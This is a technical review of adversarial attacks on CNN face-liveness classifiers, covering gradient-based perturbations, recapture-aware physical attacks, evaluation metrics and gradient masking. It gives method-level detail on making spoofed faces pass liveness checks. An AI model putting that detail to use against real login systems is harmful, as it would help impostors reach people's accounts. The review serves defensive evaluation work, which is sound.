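# Adversarial defences for CNN spoof classifiers in face liveness detection

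## What a spoof classifier does and how an adversarial image fools it

Face liveness detection determines whether the face in front of a camera belongs to a living person or is a likeness, such as a printed photo, a video on a screen or a mask. Banks, phone makers and online services need it because face recognition alone compares features, which a good photo of the account holder reproduces. Researchers call showing such a likeness to the camera a presentation attack, and also call the defence "face anti-spoofing" or "presentation attack detection".

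Many current systems use a convolutional neural network (CNN), called the spoof classifier, to decide whether a face is live or a spoof. The CNN slides small learned filters across each face image and gives the image a score between 0 (spoof) and 1 (live).

Like other neural networks, a spoof classifier can give a very different score after a small, calculated change to an image, even though a person comparing the two versions would see no difference. An image changed this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers have tried to remove this weakness by changing how they train the classifier, adding a second output or a second network, cleaning the image first, and controlling which images can reach the classifier.

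### One image through a face login

Suppose a customer logs in to an account by phone, and the app uploads a camera frame to a server. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* describes a web demonstration of the next steps, which Raha and Chae (2025) built at the internet company Rakuten. A face detector finds the face and landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. The software then crops the face, scales it to the size the CNN expects (32 × 32 pixels in their case, though 224 × 224 is more usual) and passes it to the spoof classifier.

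If the score reaches a threshold the operator has set, the image goes on to face matching. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe this stage in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*. The software first rotates and scales the face to a standard position. A second network then converts it into a feature vector, a list of numbers describing the face, and the system measures how similar that vector is to the one from the customer's enrolled photo. If the similarity reaches a second threshold, the system treats the two faces as a match.

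Yu, Qin and colleagues (2021) call this order the serial scheme in their survey, *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing*. In a parallel scheme, both networks score the same image and the system combines the two scores. Under the serial scheme, an attacker has to pass two separate tests. A decent print of the account holder will often pass the matching test, so the spoof classifier is the main obstacle. Any change to the image has to raise the liveness score without spoiling the match. Under the parallel scheme, a very strong match could make up for a middling liveness score, depending on the rule for combining them.

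If an attacker prints or displays an altered image, the alterations must survive the distortions added when the camera recaptures it. An injection attack bypasses the camera and delivers the altered pixels intact.

### The cues, and why most of them are faint

Liu, Jourabloo and Liu (2018), in *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing*, list what separates a spoof image from a live one: lost skin detail, distorted colour, moiré patterns, deformed shape, and artefacts such as reflections. Detail and colour suffer because a printer or screen cannot reproduce every pore and every colour, and shape is deformed because a sheet of paper bends in ways that a head does not. Moiré patterns are the wavy bands that appear when a camera photographs a screen. The screen and the camera's sensor are both grids of pixels, and two grids of slightly different spacing interfere with each other. This effect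 is called aliasing, and *Learning Multiple Explainable and Generalizable Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (2022) attributes the moiré patterns in replayed videos to it.

Missing depth is another cue. On a real face, the nose is nearer to the camera than the cheeks, while every point on a sheet of paper facing the camera is at about the same distance. An ordinary camera does not measure distance, so the network has to infer it from subtle differences in texture. Systems that work on video can also use motion, or the slight changes in skin brightness with each heartbeat. Yu and colleagues consider motion and pulse less reliable against replayed video, because a video of a living person reproduces much of both.

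Most of these signals are weak. Yu and colleagues contrast the task with guessing gender from a photo, where a network can use hair style or face shape. Spoof cues have little to do with whose face it is, and even people find them hard to see.

An experiment on image size supports this. Khan (2026, *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*) trained one small model at four resolutions on ROSE-Youtu, a set of videos of 20 people with prints, replays and paper masks as the spoofs. The average of the model's two error rates (spoofs accepted and live faces rejected) was 0.61% at 512 × 512 pixels, 0.82% at 256 × 256, 1.64% at 128 × 128 and 7.70% at 64 × 64. A face is still easy to recognise at 64 pixels across, so the error presumably rose because fine texture was lost. Khan also found that the model's learned filters had about 17.6 times as much energy at high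 spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, as at low ones.

A CNN spoof classifier relies on small differences between neighbouring pixels, and an attacker can add such differences without anyone noticing. This probably makes spoof classifiers easier to fool than networks that rely on large shapes, but Khan's measurements do not test that directly.

A CNN that learns only from the labels "live" and "spoof" may rely on anything that separates the two groups in its training images, such as the bezel of a screen, an example given by Liu and colleagues. Such a model fails when an attacker keeps the bezel out of the frame. Raha and Chae, by contrast, deliberately used the surroundings. They included crops with a margin around the face, so that the edge of the paper or screen could show, and their network of only 170,000 parameters reached an average error of 2.7% on their own dataset. Little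 fine texture can survive at 32 × 32 pixels, so the margin may account for much of that result. Their test images came from ten people and were all taken with the same model of tablet.

### Three common designs

The simplest spoof classifier outputs a single score. Training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the score moves away from the correct label.

A pixel-wise design produces a coarse grid of scores, one for each region of the face. The training target is all ones for a live face and all zeros for a spoof. Anjith George and Sébastien Marcel introduced this design in 2019 with a CNN, DeepPixBiS. Training on every region makes the network less likely to rely on a single shortcut, but the target is wrong for spoofs that cover only part of a face. Someone wearing printed glasses has real skin on both cheeks, and the all-zero grid labels that skin as fake.

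In the depth-map design, the network estimates the shape of the face. Liu and colleagues used a 32 × 32 map with values from 1 at the nearest point of a live face to 0 at the furthest, and set the whole map to 0 for spoofs. Their final score adds the squared size of the estimated map to the squared size of an estimated pulse signal, so a flat face with no pulse scores near zero. The design is weak against rigid masks and mannequin heads because they have real depth.

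The designs are similar from an attacker's point of view. Each computes a final score from the pixels using smooth or nearly smooth operations, so anyone who has the model can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect that score.

### How a small change raises the score

Write the image as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1, the classifier's score as f(x), and the threshold as τ. The image is a spoof and the classifier rejects it, so f(x) < τ. An adversarial example is then an image

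x′ = x + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and f(x′) ≥ τ.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the budget more generally as a set of allowed changes that should leave the image looking the same to a person. A limit on each pixel conveniently approximates this, and they note that better notions of visual similarity have yet to be worked out.

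To find δ, the attacker uses the loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. A high loss means that the network is badly wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed taking a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full budget.

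A classifier with three pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. It computes z = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 1 and turns z into a score with the logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The threshold is 0.5 and the budget is 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| Gradient of the loss | 1.80 | −2.70 | 0.90 |
| Change | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
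| Value after | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Before the step, z = 2.0 − 2.4 + 1.2 − 1 = −0.2 and the score is 0.45, so the classifier correctly rejects the spoof. The loss for a spoof is −ln(1 − score), and its gradient is the score times the weights, which gives the third row. After the step, z = 2.12 − 2.22 + 1.26 − 1 = 0.16 and the score is 0.54, so the classifier accepts the image as live. z rises by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.03 × (4 + 6 + 2) = 0.36.

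With only three pixels, this works only if the weights are large, but a real image has enough pixels for small weights to suffice. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the step moves z by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even if the average weight is only 0.001, a budget of 0.03 moves z by about 4.5, enough to raise a score from 0.10 to 0.91. If all the weights have that size, random noise that moves each value up or down by 0.03 typically shifts z by only about 0.01, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. This is why a classifier can cope with ordinary camera noise and still fail against a computed change that is no larger.

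For a linear classifier, the single step is the worst possible change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Their budget was 0.25, which is far too large a change to hide in a photo of a face.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks, too, behave almost linearly around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found evidence against it. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum of many small changes still explains how an imperceptible perturbation can have a large effect, but it does not fully describe what happens inside a deep network, and a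 single straight step may miss the best attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking many short steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new image. The projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit. In the three-pixel example, steps of 0.01 reach the same image as before after three rounds, and a fourth round changes nothing because the projection undoes it. On a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, and recomputing it lets the attack follow those changes.

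Mądry and colleagues treated PGD as a standard test because they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. When they started the attack on individual images from 100,000 random points within the budget, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The conjecture depends on the gradients being informative, and a defence that scrambles them can defeat PGD without fixing the underlying weakness.

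The formula also assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights. Without them, an attacker can query the service for scores and estimate the direction, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it transfers. In *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024), Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division rated the likelihood of a digital adversarial attack as low for this reason, and that of presentation and deepfake attacks as high. The ratings are based on the team's judgement, not on a count of incidents.

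### The attacker wants only one kind of mistake

In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker can alter any image to produce any wrong answer. That makes sense for face matching, where Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish between impersonation, in which the attacker wants the system to accept a false match, and obfuscation, in which the attacker wants it to reject a true one.

An impersonator holding up a photo and a person hiding their identity, perhaps behind heavy makeup or a mask, both need a high liveness score from the spoof classifier. Neither gains anything if the classifier rejects a genuine live face, since a rejected login doesn't give access to an account. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction in their glossary, where a higher false acceptance rate means more vulnerability and a higher false rejection rate means more friction for users.

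So in the formulas above, y is always "spoof" and the attack always pushes the score upwards. Live faces matter because a defence can inadvertently make the classifier so strict that it rejects honest customers.

### Counting the errors

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attack images that the classifier accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live faces that it rejects as spoofs. The average classification error rate (ACER) is the mean of the two.

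In a hypothetical test, a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 receives 100 live faces and 200 spoofs, then the same 200 spoofs after an attacker has run PGD on each.

| Images | Accepted as live | Rejected as spoof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live faces, unaltered | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Spoofs, unaltered | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Spoofs, with perturbation | 150 | 50 | 200 |

- APCER is 10/200 = 5%.
- BPCER is 4/100 = 4%.
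- ACER is (5% + 4%)/2 = 4.5%.
- Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered images, is (96 + 190)/300 = 95.3%.
- Attack success rate, the share of attacked images that achieve the attacker's goal, is 150/200 = 75%.
- Robust accuracy, the share of correct answers on adversarial examples, is 50/200 = 25%.

The last two figures depend on which images are counted. Ten of the spoofs got through before anyone altered them. If those ten still get through but are left out of the count, the attack success rate is 140/190, or 73.7%. Including the 100 unaltered live faces in the robust accuracy raises it to (96 + 50)/300, or 48.7%, nearly double, although the attack is as effective as before. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

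All of these rates also depend on the threshold. Here is the same invented classifier at four settings:

| Threshold | APCER | BPCER | ACER | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 1% | 6.5% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4% | 4.5% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 9% | 5.5% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 22% | 11.25% | 35% |

Raising the threshold rejects more spoofs but also more genuine customers. At 0.9 the attack works less than half as often as at 0.5, but more than one genuine login in five fails. A paper could present this as a defence if it reported the attack success rate and left out BPCER, the proportion of genuine attempts rejected as spoofs.

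Researchers usually fix the threshold before testing so that they can't pick whichever one makes the test results look best. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, choose the threshold at which the two error rates are equal on a separate development set and apply it unchanged to the test set. Some papers report HTER (half total error rate), which averages the rate of accepted spoofs and the rate of rejected live faces, as ACER does.

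### How accurate current models are on ordinary spoofs

By these measures, small models now do very well on the standard datasets. In *Flow Augmentation and Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Jabbar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 3.46 million parameters by distillation, training it partly to match the scores of a larger network. The larger network also received a map of how each pixel moves between two video frames, but the small one needs only a single image. On OULU-NPU, a set of prints and screen replays recorded with 55 people and six phone models, the small network had an APCER of 0.14% and a BPCER of 0.56%, for an ACER of 0.35%. It processed 52 frames per second on a small embedded computer.

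The HTER was 5.78% on SiW-Mv2, a harder dataset with 14 kinds of attack, including makeup and partial coverings. Khan's model, which is similar in size, had a lower HTER of 3.11% on SiW-Mv2 and an ACER of 0.42% on OULU-NPU.

These results are for unaltered images from the same dataset as the training images, and error rates can be much higher on other datasets. Lorenz and colleagues trained DeepPixBiS on each of four older datasets and tested it on unaltered images from all four. Its ACER averaged 3.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 43.1% when they did not; random guessing would give 50%. After training on one of the four, Replay-Attack, it made no errors on that dataset's test images but had an ACER of between 47.4% and 61.3% on the other three. InternViT-6B, a much larger pretrained network, had the lowest same-dataset error in their comparison, 1.6%, but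 its error rose to 32.0% on unfamiliar datasets.

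## Adversarial images shown to a real camera

The attacks described so far change the pixels of a file. An attacker in front of a phone has to print or display that file, and the phone then takes a new photo of it. For *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019) built a complete face login in their laboratory to find out how much of an attack survives this step. A journal version followed in 2020 as *Adversarial examples for replay attacks against CNN-based face recognition with anti-spoofing capability*.

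They argue that an attacker who can feed files straight into the system doesn't need an adversarial example. An ordinary photo of the victim is a photo of a living person, so the spoof classifier should score it as live. This is probably a little overstated, because a photo from the web has its own lighting and compression, and classifiers make many errors on unfamiliar images. Still, this argument is why they treat the camera as the main test.

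### Recapture adds the traces back

An attacker can compute a perturbation that hides the traces of a screen in an image file, but displaying the file to the camera adds new traces, which a spoof classifier is trained to detect. Printed glasses that fool a face matcher must also work when captured by a camera, but face matchers are not trained to treat signs of recapture as evidence of a spoof.

Choosing the starting image is awkward for the same reason. The victim's original photo already scores as live, so it contains no spoof traces for the attack to hide. Zhang and colleagues therefore displayed the photo on a screen, photographed it with a second phone of the same model as the login phone, and computed the perturbation on that second photo. The altered image has been recaptured twice by the time it reaches the classifier.

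Recapture also damages the perturbation. Slight blur averages pixels the attacker raised with neighbours the attacker lowered, so the changes partly cancel. A small tilt moves every change to a slightly different place on the face.

### Averaging over simulated captures

Zhang and colleagues adapted a method called expectation over transformation, which other researchers had developed for attacks on object recognition. The attacker simulates many random captures and looks for one perturbation that works on average across all of them. If r stands for one simulated capture, the attacker chooses δ to make the average of

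f(r(x + δ))

as high as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps δ small. As before, f is the liveness score and x is the spoof image.

Some invented scores show why this changes the result. The threshold is 0.5.

| Simulated capture | Score with perturbation A | Score with perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the file itself) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Slight tilt | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Slight blur | 0.15 | 0.65 |
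| Dimmer screen | 0.30 | 0.75 |

An attack that evaluates only the file selects A, which fails under every distortion. Over the three distorted captures, A averages 0.22 and B averages 0.70, so an attack that uses this average selects B.

The simulation in the 2019 experiment covered changes of geometry, brightness, colour and blur, but not moiré patterns. Presumably the attack raised the score enough to succeed despite whatever the second recapture added, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this separately.

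### The 2019 experiment

The team's login system found the face, identified the person, and then passed the cropped face to the spoof classifier. The classifier was VGG-16, a CNN already trained on everyday photographs, and they retrained some of its layers on about 30,000 spoof images and 13,000 live ones. It was 93.2% accurate on test images of people who were not in the training data.

All the spoof images in the training data were taken with the laboratory phone, whereas the live images came directly from the videos of an existing dataset, REPLAY-MOBILE, so the network may have learned to recognise the phone as well as the screen. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the system would reject a living person in front of that phone.

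The team prepared 160 spoof images of 9 people for the attacks. The classifier rejected all 160 when the team displayed them unaltered, so the perturbations very likely caused the acceptances below. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. The team tried five standard attacks and their own recapture-aware attack, each at two strengths. The table gives success rates for the recapture-aware attack and two of the standard ones.

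| Attack | Strength | File fed to the classifier | Image shown to the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step along the gradient's sign | Stronger | 85.0% | 27.0% |
| Single step along the gradient's sign | Weaker | 87.3% | 8.8% |
| Basic iterative method, a relative of PGD | Stronger | 100% | 42.2% |
| Basic iterative method, a relative of PGD | Weaker | 100% | 28.5% |
| Recapture-aware | Stronger | 100% | 82.5% |
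| Recapture-aware | Weaker | 100% | 75.0% |

The five standard attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time on files and 9% to 42% of the time through the camera. The last column is also the stricter measure, because the system had to recognise the victim as well as accept the image as live.

These perturbations were larger than the 8/255 budget common in digital tests. Zhang and colleagues measured average peak signal-to-noise ratios of 22.0 and 24.7 decibels, which correspond to typical changes of about 20 and 15 levels out of 255. A person comparing the images could see the difference, but nobody is watching when a customer logs in at home.

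The spoof classifier stopped nearly all the attacks that failed. At the stronger setting, 28 of the 160 images failed, 26 at the spoof classifier and 2 at the matcher. At the weaker setting, 40 failed, 2 of them at the matcher. The matcher was fairly easy to pass because it assigned each face to the most similar enrolled person, so an altered face failed only if it looked more like another enrolled person. A bank that requires a minimum similarity might stop more of these images.

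Some altered faces did not line up with the rest of the picture, so a simple defence could look for that misalignment. However, after the team corrected 100 images by hand, 80% of them still passed the liveness check.

### Three attempts at one login

Most logins allow more than one try, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated the chance of at least one success in three. For one of the nine people, 9 of the 20 stronger images failed. If the attacker picks three different images at random, the chance that all three fail is

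9/20 × 8/19 × 7/18 = 7.37%.

A single image works only 55% of the time, but an attacker who tries three different images gets in 92.63% of the time. If no more than two of a person's images fail, at least one of the three must work, so the attacker always gets in.

The average was 97.04% for the stronger images and 95.82% for the weaker ones. These are rough estimates because they cover only nine people, and individual results varied a lot. For one person, 12 of 20 stronger images failed but only 5 of 20 weaker ones. For another, no stronger images failed but 10 weaker ones did.

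The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know which images work best. That assumption seems to favour the defender, because this attacker already has the model and a matching phone and could test images beforehand.

If a defence cut the success rate from 82.5% to 20% per attempt, an attacker allowed three attempts per session would still get in during about 49% of sessions. This assumes the attempts are independent, so that all three fail with probability 0.8³ = 0.512.

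| Success per attempt | Success within three independent attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 48.8% |
| 5% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% |

To keep the session figure below 5%, the defence has to hold each attempt to about 1.7%. Keeping it below 1% requires about 0.33% per attempt.

Attempts on the same account may not be independent. If the images always work for one customer in five and never for the rest, the success rate over three tries would stay at 20%. Real systems with the same average probably fall between 20% and 49%, and only repeated trials on the same identities can show where. A cap on attempts helps whether or not they are independent, if the attacker can't reset it.

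### Ten newer classifiers

*AdvGen* (Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-written list of distortions with learned distortions. It used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real examples. One such system learned from the OULU-NPU dataset how printing and replaying change an image of a live face. A second learned to produce perturbations that withstand those changes while keeping the face recognisable as the same person.

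The adversarial images were printed on one printer or displayed on two screens, then shown to ten published spoof classifiers. Between 75.15% and 84.67% of the attacks passed as live, depending on the classifier. The figure was 78.22% for CDCN++, whose filters respond partly to differences between neighbouring pixels.

Six standard attacks succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on files, but only 23% to 41% of the time in the physical test with a camera. Zhang and colleagues had found similar results four years earlier with a different classifier and different equipment, so the drop is fairly well established.

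The size of the improvement from recapture-aware methods is less certain. When Patnaik and colleagues ran the older method, which averages over generic distortions, it succeeded only 48% to 58% of the time, compared with 82.5% in 2019. The newer classifiers may be harder to fool. The 2019 team had also matched its attack closely to one phone and one screen, and researchers don't always tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

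Patnaik and colleagues give a success rate of "up to" 82.01% in their abstract but 81.02% in their comparison of digital and physical attacks, probably because two digits were swapped. Neither figure is the maximum, which is 84.67%.

The success rates count only whether the classifier accepted the image as live, not whether the face passed the identity check. This matters because, in the team's own tests, perturbations trained without the identity-preserving term still fooled the spoof classifier but failed that check. The tables also omit results for unaltered prints of the same faces, so readers cannot tell how many of the attacks would have passed without any perturbation.

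It's also unclear how much the attacker needs to know. Patnaik's 2024 master's thesis, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Face Presentation Attack Detection Systems*, classifies AdvGen as a black-box attack, meaning one made without access to the model's internals. However, the 2023 experiments added gradient steps to the generator's output, and the team did not specify which model supplied the gradients. An operator therefore can't tell from these results whether keeping the classifier secret would help.

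Neither team tested a defence, and both left it to future work. The thesis has chapters on white-box and black-box attacks but no chapter on defences. Among these camera-oriented studies, the nearest equivalent is *Outsmarting Biometric Imposters* (Ogino, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2024), which proposed physical adversarial attacks on an iris-recognition system and a defence that fine-tunes the system's spoof detector.

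### Camera tests from 2025 and 2026

Most recent physical attacks target the face matcher. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, projected computed patterns of light onto a face, partly because earlier physical attacks on matchers often failed liveness detection. The attack in *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) displays a patch on a smartphone to stop a face matcher from recognising the phone's owner through a real camera. The paper does not test whether a spoof can pass as live.

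In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tested spoof classifiers through a camera. They placed an angled sheet of glass between the camera and a face so that the reflection of a second face, shown on a tablet, appeared over the first. The attack involves no computed perturbation. Three classifiers accepted roughly 80% to 96% of the attack frames as live.

Those percentages are very weak evidence about the reflection, because Fitzsimmons and Czajka used no living subjects. Their "live" faces were photos on a laptop screen. Without the reflection, the three classifiers accepted 94.3%, 89.8% and 95.0% of these frames. With the reflection at full strength, they accepted 94.5%, 79.5% and 89.3%, so two of the classifiers accepted fewer frames than before. Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that human subjects would not have changed their main findings. That is hard to accept for the spoof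 classifiers, because the baseline was itself a replay attack. The more worrying result is that all three classifiers accepted a plain photo on a laptop about nine times in ten.

Their results for face matchers are more useful here because they show how successes cluster. With thresholds set to accept 1% of impostors, the matcher most easily fooled into recognising the reflected person accepted 7.26% of frames. If the roughly 85 frames in each video had been independent attempts, nearly all the videos would have contained at least one success, but only 27 of 100 did. Some pairs of faces evidently worked far better than others. The same may be true of repeated logins, in which case a calculation that assumes independent attempts overstates the danger for most customers and understates it for a few.

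### What a defender has to test

Testing only on image files exaggerates the threat from standard attacks, which mostly fail at the camera, and can't show whether a defence still works once recapture has altered the image. Testing standard attacks with a real camera is also inadequate. In the 2019 experiment, at least 58% of them failed with no defence in place, so a defender could easily credit the defence with failures caused by the screen and camera. The test needs attacks that allow for recapture, and it has to show the same images to the undefended classifier and include unaltered spoofs and living people.

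The test also needs several phones, screens and printers. Spoof classifiers make large errors on unfamiliar datasets, and Lorenz, George and Marcel note in *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) that a change of sensor or lighting can be enough to cause them. Fingerprint systems have the same problem. In the competition reported in *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025), one detector was at least 95% accurate on images from iPhone and Galaxy phones but only 56% accurate on images from a Huawei phone missing from its training data. A defence could similarly look strong on one phone because the attack was tuned for another.

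The test should include both the spoof classifier and the face matcher, because the attacker has to pass both. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) points out that attacks that work well on a matcher alone become less practical when a spoof classifier is present, because the classifier catches many of them. The figure that matters to an operator is the share of sessions in which the same image passes both networks.

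Finally, the tester has to repeat attempts on each identity, up to the number the service allows, and make enough attempts overall to support a claim about the success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a defence meets the 1.7% limit would therefore take about 180 attempts without a success, and the 0.33% limit would take about 900. The 160 images in the 2019 experiment would not quite have been enough for the 1.7% limit, even if all of them had failed.

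## Undefended liveness models under attack, and what makes a test valid

Camera tests are slow, and the screen and camera cause failures of their own, so researchers attack image files to measure the classifier alone. Xu and colleagues at Amazon did this in 2024, using spoof images from OULU-NPU and published spoof classifiers that had no defence against adversarial examples.

Most of their results are for two classifiers, CDCN and SAFAS. CDCN has the same kind of filters as its successor, CDCN++, which AdvGen fooled through a camera. The team trained CDCN on OULU-NPU itself. SAFAS uses ResNet-18, a common small CNN, and the team trained it on three other datasets.

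The white-box attack was PGD with a budget of 8, presumably 8 out of 255 pixel levels. The query attack, SimBA, changes the image, gets a new score from the classifier, and keeps changes that help the attack. The table gives the APCER, the share of spoofs accepted as live.

| Attack | CDCN | SAFAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| PGD, 1 step | 14.5% | 93.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.8% | 100% |
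| Query attack, 1 query | 36.1% | 15.1% |
| Query attack, 10 queries | 45.6% | 16.9% |
| Query attack, 100 queries | 57.2% | 17.8% |
| Query attack, 1,000 queries | 62.3% | 22.9% |

A single gradient step made SAFAS accept about 92% of the spoofs it had previously rejected, but 1,000 queries barely affected it. CDCN did much better than SAFAS against PGD and much worse against queries. If a study uses only one of these attacks, that choice determines which model appears more robust.

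### When the attacker with less information does better

In the CDCN column, white-box PGD reached 40.8% and the query attack reached 62.3%, which is a warning sign. A white-box attacker can do everything a query attacker can, because anyone who has the model can also query it for scores. The best white-box attack therefore can't be weaker than the best query attack at the same budget.

One possible explanation is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack. The three-pixel classifier from the first section shows how this can happen. Multiplying its weights and constant by 1,000 leaves every decision the same, because z keeps its sign, but z for the spoof image changes from −0.2 to −200. The score is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero at ordinary 32-bit precision. The gradient of the loss is the score times the weights, so it is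 also zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

A tester would record an attack success rate of 0%. But the altered image computed on the original classifier still works on the new one, where it gives z = 160 and a score of 1, because the boundary between live and spoof hasn't moved. An attacker who has the weights can also succeed by using the gradient of z instead of the gradient of the loss.

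CDCN may have a problem of this kind, but the Amazon results don't establish it. Xu and colleagues give a budget for PGD but not for the query attack. If the query attack could make larger changes, that alone may explain why it outperformed PGD. PGD also ran for only 10 steps, and its success rate was still rising steeply between the first step and the tenth.

The APCER more than tripled after one query, which is odd. Small random changes mostly cancel out, so a single blind change within a budget of 8 should rarely flip a decision. Either the first change was large or CDCN is unusually sensitive to noise. The second is plausible, because noise alters the differences between neighbouring pixels that CDCN's filters measure. Xu and colleagues credit the same filters for CDCN's resistance to PGD. A tester could settle the matter by running both attacks at the same budget, giving PGD many more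 steps, and adding random noise of the same size as a control.

### The transfer results, with the headings corrected

Xu and colleagues also computed perturbations on one classifier (the surrogate) and tried them on another (the victim). This part of the test included a third published model, MDFAS. Their table and text are inconsistent about which model was the surrogate and which was the victim.

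The error rate on live faces (BPCER) provides a check. The attack alters only spoofs, so the BPCER in each row should equal the attacked model's ordinary BPCER, which the paper reports elsewhere as 6.39% for CDCN, 6.94% for SAFAS and 1.39% for MDFAS.

| Victim as printed | Surrogate as printed | BPCER in that row | Model with that BPCER | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCN | SAFAS | 6.94% | SAFAS | 16.5% |
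| CDCN | MDFAS | 1.39% | MDFAS | 13.3% |
| SAFAS | CDCN | 6.39% | CDCN | 72.4% |
| SAFAS | MDFAS | 1.39% | MDFAS | 17.8% |

In all four rows, the BPCER belongs to the model printed as the surrogate, so the two headings are probably swapped. Switching them back also makes the table agree with the text, which describes strong transfer from SAFAS to CDCN and weak transfer from CDCN to the other two.

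With the headings swapped, perturbations from SAFAS raised CDCN's APCER from 11.2% to 72.4% and MDFAS's from 4.2% to 17.8%. Perturbations from CDCN raised MDFAS's APCER to 13.3% but left SAFAS's almost unchanged at 16.5%. Keeping the model secret would therefore have protected SAFAS well but given CDCN almost no protection.

The 72.4% is also well above the 40.8% that PGD achieved with full access to CDCN, so two attacks with less information did better than the white-box one. This would be strong evidence of gradient masking if the budgets matched, but the origin of the transferred images is unclear. According to the text, they came from 100 steps of the query attack and had an APCER of 100% on the surrogate. Yet in the query results, 100 queries reached only 57.2% on CDCN and 17.8% on SAFAS. PGD did reach 100% on SAFAS, so the images may have come from PGD or a longer run of the query attack.

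### Face parts and depth sensors

More elaborate designs were also easy to fool. In *AdvFAS*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) attacked three published classifiers before proposing their own defence. The first, HRFP, had won a competition on detecting realistic 3D masks. It cuts the face into parts and gives each part to its own network. CMFL combines a colour image with a depth channel from an extra sensor. DBMNet has two branches and is designed to work on unfamiliar datasets.

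The team ran five attacks on the WMCA dataset, which includes prints, replays and masks, and on the CASIA-SURF 3DMask dataset. Each cell gives the success rate on WMCA, then on 3DMask.

| Attack | HRFP | CMFL | DBMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 90.1% / 71.8% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| PGD | 87.4% / 80.0% | 97.6% / 99.8% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Patch | 81.2% / 73.6% | 86.9% / 98.1% | 100% / 100% |
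| DeepFool | 90.0% / 74.2% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| AutoAttack | 97.0% / 88.4% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 99.8% |

C&W and DeepFool look for the smallest change that flips the decision, while the patch attack makes a large change in one area of the face. HRFP was the most robust model, but at least 71.8% of attacks on it succeeded. Splitting the face into parts, as HRFP does, doesn't protect a model from an attacker who can follow the gradient through every part.

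Chen and colleagues used weights released by the models' developers. Their comparison doesn't give the error rates on unaltered spoofs, so some of the successes against HRFP could be spoofs that it would have accepted anyway. That is unlikely to explain the results for CMFL, because in another of their tests an ordinarily trained CMFL was 86.6% accurate on unaltered WMCA images and 2.1% on PGD images.

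The CMFL result is weak evidence about how depth sensors perform in a real login. In a file attack, the extra channel presumably just gives the attacker more numbers to change. An attacker who holds a flat print in front of a depth sensor can't choose those numbers freely, so the sensor may still be useful as long as the attacker can't inject the depth data.

### Does the backbone matter?

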